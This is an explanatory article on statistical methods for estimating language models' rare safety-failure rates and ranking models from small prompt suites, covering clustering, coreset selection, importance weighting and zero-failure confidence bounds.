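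In *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* (2009), Chen, Kuo and Liu measured ART's bias towards the edges of a numerical input space. They divided the range of one input into 128 equal sections and counted the tests in each. For programs with four inputs and suites of 100 tests, the most and least used sections differed by about as many tests as the average section received. Correcting the bias wouldn't solve the problem, because an even spread over possible inputs wouldn't match the mix of prompts in a pool.

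Clustering the prompts first and drawing at random within each cluster keeps most of the variety and gives each prompt a known probability of being selected. The evaluator should draw at least two prompts from each cluster, since one gives no direct measure of the variation within it. The draw must be random because always picking the prompt nearest the cluster's centre gives the other prompts no chance of being selected.

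A model can fail at very different rates on similar prompts, so a single prompt can be a poor stand-in for its near copies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

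### Do diverse subsets preserve benchmark scores?

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small subsets of prompts reproduce full benchmark scores. The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. One method, farthest-first selection, works like ART but compares every unused prompt at each step instead of ten random candidates. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score, overall and within five areas such as coding and mathematics.

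| Method | Overall, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | By area, 80 prompts | By area, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Farthest-first | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 8.0% | 6.1% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Farthest-first selection estimated overall scores less accurately than random choice. It did slightly better by area with 200 prompts, but that difference is within the margin of error. Facility location, the most accurate method here, also uses only the text of the benchmark items. It chooses a suite A that maximises

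f(A) = Σ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompt i in the pool and prompt j in the suite. Every prompt in the pool counts, so a large group of similar prompts attracts representatives. Farthest-first selection ignores how many prompts each choice represents.

Part of facility location's advantage may come from treating each benchmark as a separate group, although a version without this grouping also beat random choice. Facility location doesn't draw at random, so it has no sampling probabilities for calculating a confidence interval. None of the five areas was safety, and errors of this size could hide a failure rate of 3%.

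Clustering doesn't always help either. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes tests of successive versions of one commercial AI agent. When samples contained 200 or more test items (at least 38.5% of the benchmark), two clustering methods estimated scores less accurately than random sampling. Grouping the items by difficulty still gave more accurate estimates than random sampling.

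### Looking for failures without losing the estimate

Evaluators can oversample likely failures and still estimate how often a model fails if they record each input's probability of being selected. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) drew 200 images at a time from 60,500 handwritten digits that stood in for the images a classifier would receive in use. Random draws exposed 14.6 errors on average, while drawing images in proportion to the classifier's uncertainty exposed 69.8. After weighting to correct for the uneven selection, the accuracy estimates were about as good as those from random draws.

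A more aggressive method, DeepEST, exposed 80.5 errors but gave significantly worse estimates. On a harder set of images with 100 classes, random and stratified sampling estimated accuracy better than sampling by uncertainty. An image that the classifier labels with high confidence has a small chance of selection, so if the label is wrong, the error gets a large weight. The estimate from one of the methods jumped whenever this happened.

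A network's internal activations can also help estimate how often it fails. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reinterprets structural coverage as a way to reduce the variance of such an estimate. Its method picks inputs whose mix of activations resembles the mix in operation, rather than inputs that trigger new activations. In the digit experiment, it exposed 15.6 errors, about as many as random sampling.

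Oversampling saves the most model runs when failures are very rare. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, an evaluator needs about 10 million random draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156 on mathematics questions made from templates with changeable names and numbers. In one template, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

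Their method learns which values tend to cause failures and samples those more often. It still draws some questions from the original distribution, so every question can be selected. It then weights each failure by the question's original probability of selection divided by its new one. The study's questions had known correct answers, but on safety prompts, a judge's false alarms could easily outnumber failures this rare.

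Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to responses. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the results to estimate how often the original would fail. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10–20 times fewer responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled only from the original model, but repeatedly shifted effort towards partial responses that seemed likely to end in a failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals, while an outside tester can group prompts and weight the results using only the prompts' text.

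### What no failures in 300 tests means

If a model fails on 1% of a pool, the chance that 300 independent random draws contain no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the pool's failure rate is below about 1%. For n draws with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so 100 draws give a bound of about 3%. This assumes that the judge didn't miss any failures.

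If a model passes all 300 prompts in a suite chosen for diversity, that result doesn't put an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts includes 1,000 close variations on one attack, and the model fails on half of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate on the pool is 5%. If the diversity rule picks only three of the variations, the model passes all three, and therefore the whole suite, about one time in eight. With 300 prompts drawn at random from the pool, it would pass them all about one time in five million.

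The bound would still hold if the diverse suite were at least as likely as a random one to reveal failures. This needs evidence, because the wrong distance measure can make a suite worse than a random one, as Yoon and colleagues found on several language tasks.

Stratified draws do support a bound, but it can be weaker. If 50 draws from the 900 near copies and 50 from the 100 varied prompts produce no failures, any undetected failures could all be among the near copies, where the failure rate could be almost 6%. The bound for the whole pool is then about 5%, compared with 3% when 100 draws from the whole pool produce no failures.

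### From the pool to real use

The pool's failure rate has no special importance, because it depends on how many copies of each attack someone happened to write. To assess reliability in use, testers need to draw inputs at random from the operational profile. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call this step "all-important" in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*.

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of request occurs in use can replace the pool's weights with those shares. Suppose 1 in 10,000 user requests resembles the near copies and 1 in 100,000 resembles the varied prompts. If the model fails on 1% of the first kind and 20% of the second, a million user requests would include one failure of the first kind and two of the second, even though the second kind is much rarer. This estimate assumes that users' attacks succeed as often as the pool's, and it leaves out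 failures on ordinary requests, since the pool contains no such requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst failures in a large deployment from a small evaluation. They estimated each prompt's chance of producing a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

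The forecasting method assumes that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The ten riskiest of 900 random prompts show roughly what the riskiest 1% of the pool look like. The ten riskiest prompts in a diverse suite could represent a much larger or smaller share of the pool, so the forecast would rely on a wrong estimate of how rare such prompts are.

Evaluators also need to state whether they are counting failed responses or prompts that produce at least one failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 and 150 responses per prompt for a Qwen model on 5,694 safety prompts. The share of unsafe responses stayed at about 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Only the share of unsafe responses is a rate that could also hold when the model is in use.

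### Comparing two models

A diverse suite can rank two models in the wrong order, even when both are tested on the same prompts. Suppose model A has the failure rates above, 1% on near copies and 20% on varied prompts, while model B fails on 4% and 2%. On the whole pool, A is safer, with a failure rate of 2.9% against 3.8%. On a suite of 50 prompts from each group, A fails 10.5% of the time and B 3%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool restores the correct order.

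Choosing the suite adaptively against one model adds another bias. Suppose models A and B each fail on 40 of 1,000 prompts, but for different reasons, and an evaluator uses A's failures to choose further tests. A suite of 100 prompts might then contain 15 of A's failures and only about four of B's. A would appear to fail almost four times as often as B, although they fail equally often on the full set.

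Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect in ordinary language tests. They removed the questions that were easy for one model, the adversary, and then ranked 18 models on the rest. The ranking changed with the choice of adversary. Models that shared the adversary's pretrained base fell several places, except for the weakest, and none rose. Human labellers also disagreed more on the remaining questions. The filter selected for difficulty rather than diversity, but the same bias could arise whenever evaluators use one model's results to choose prompts for other models.

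A fair suite can still be too small to rank similar models reliably. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared several ways of choosing subsets, including one based on diversity. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, no method could rank two models correctly at least 80% of the time if their scores on the full test were less than 3.5 points apart. With 250 questions, random sampling was about as good as the other methods.

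Differences between well-protected models may be even smaller. With 100 random prompts, A would fail 2.9 times on average and B 3.8 times, a difference of less than one failure.
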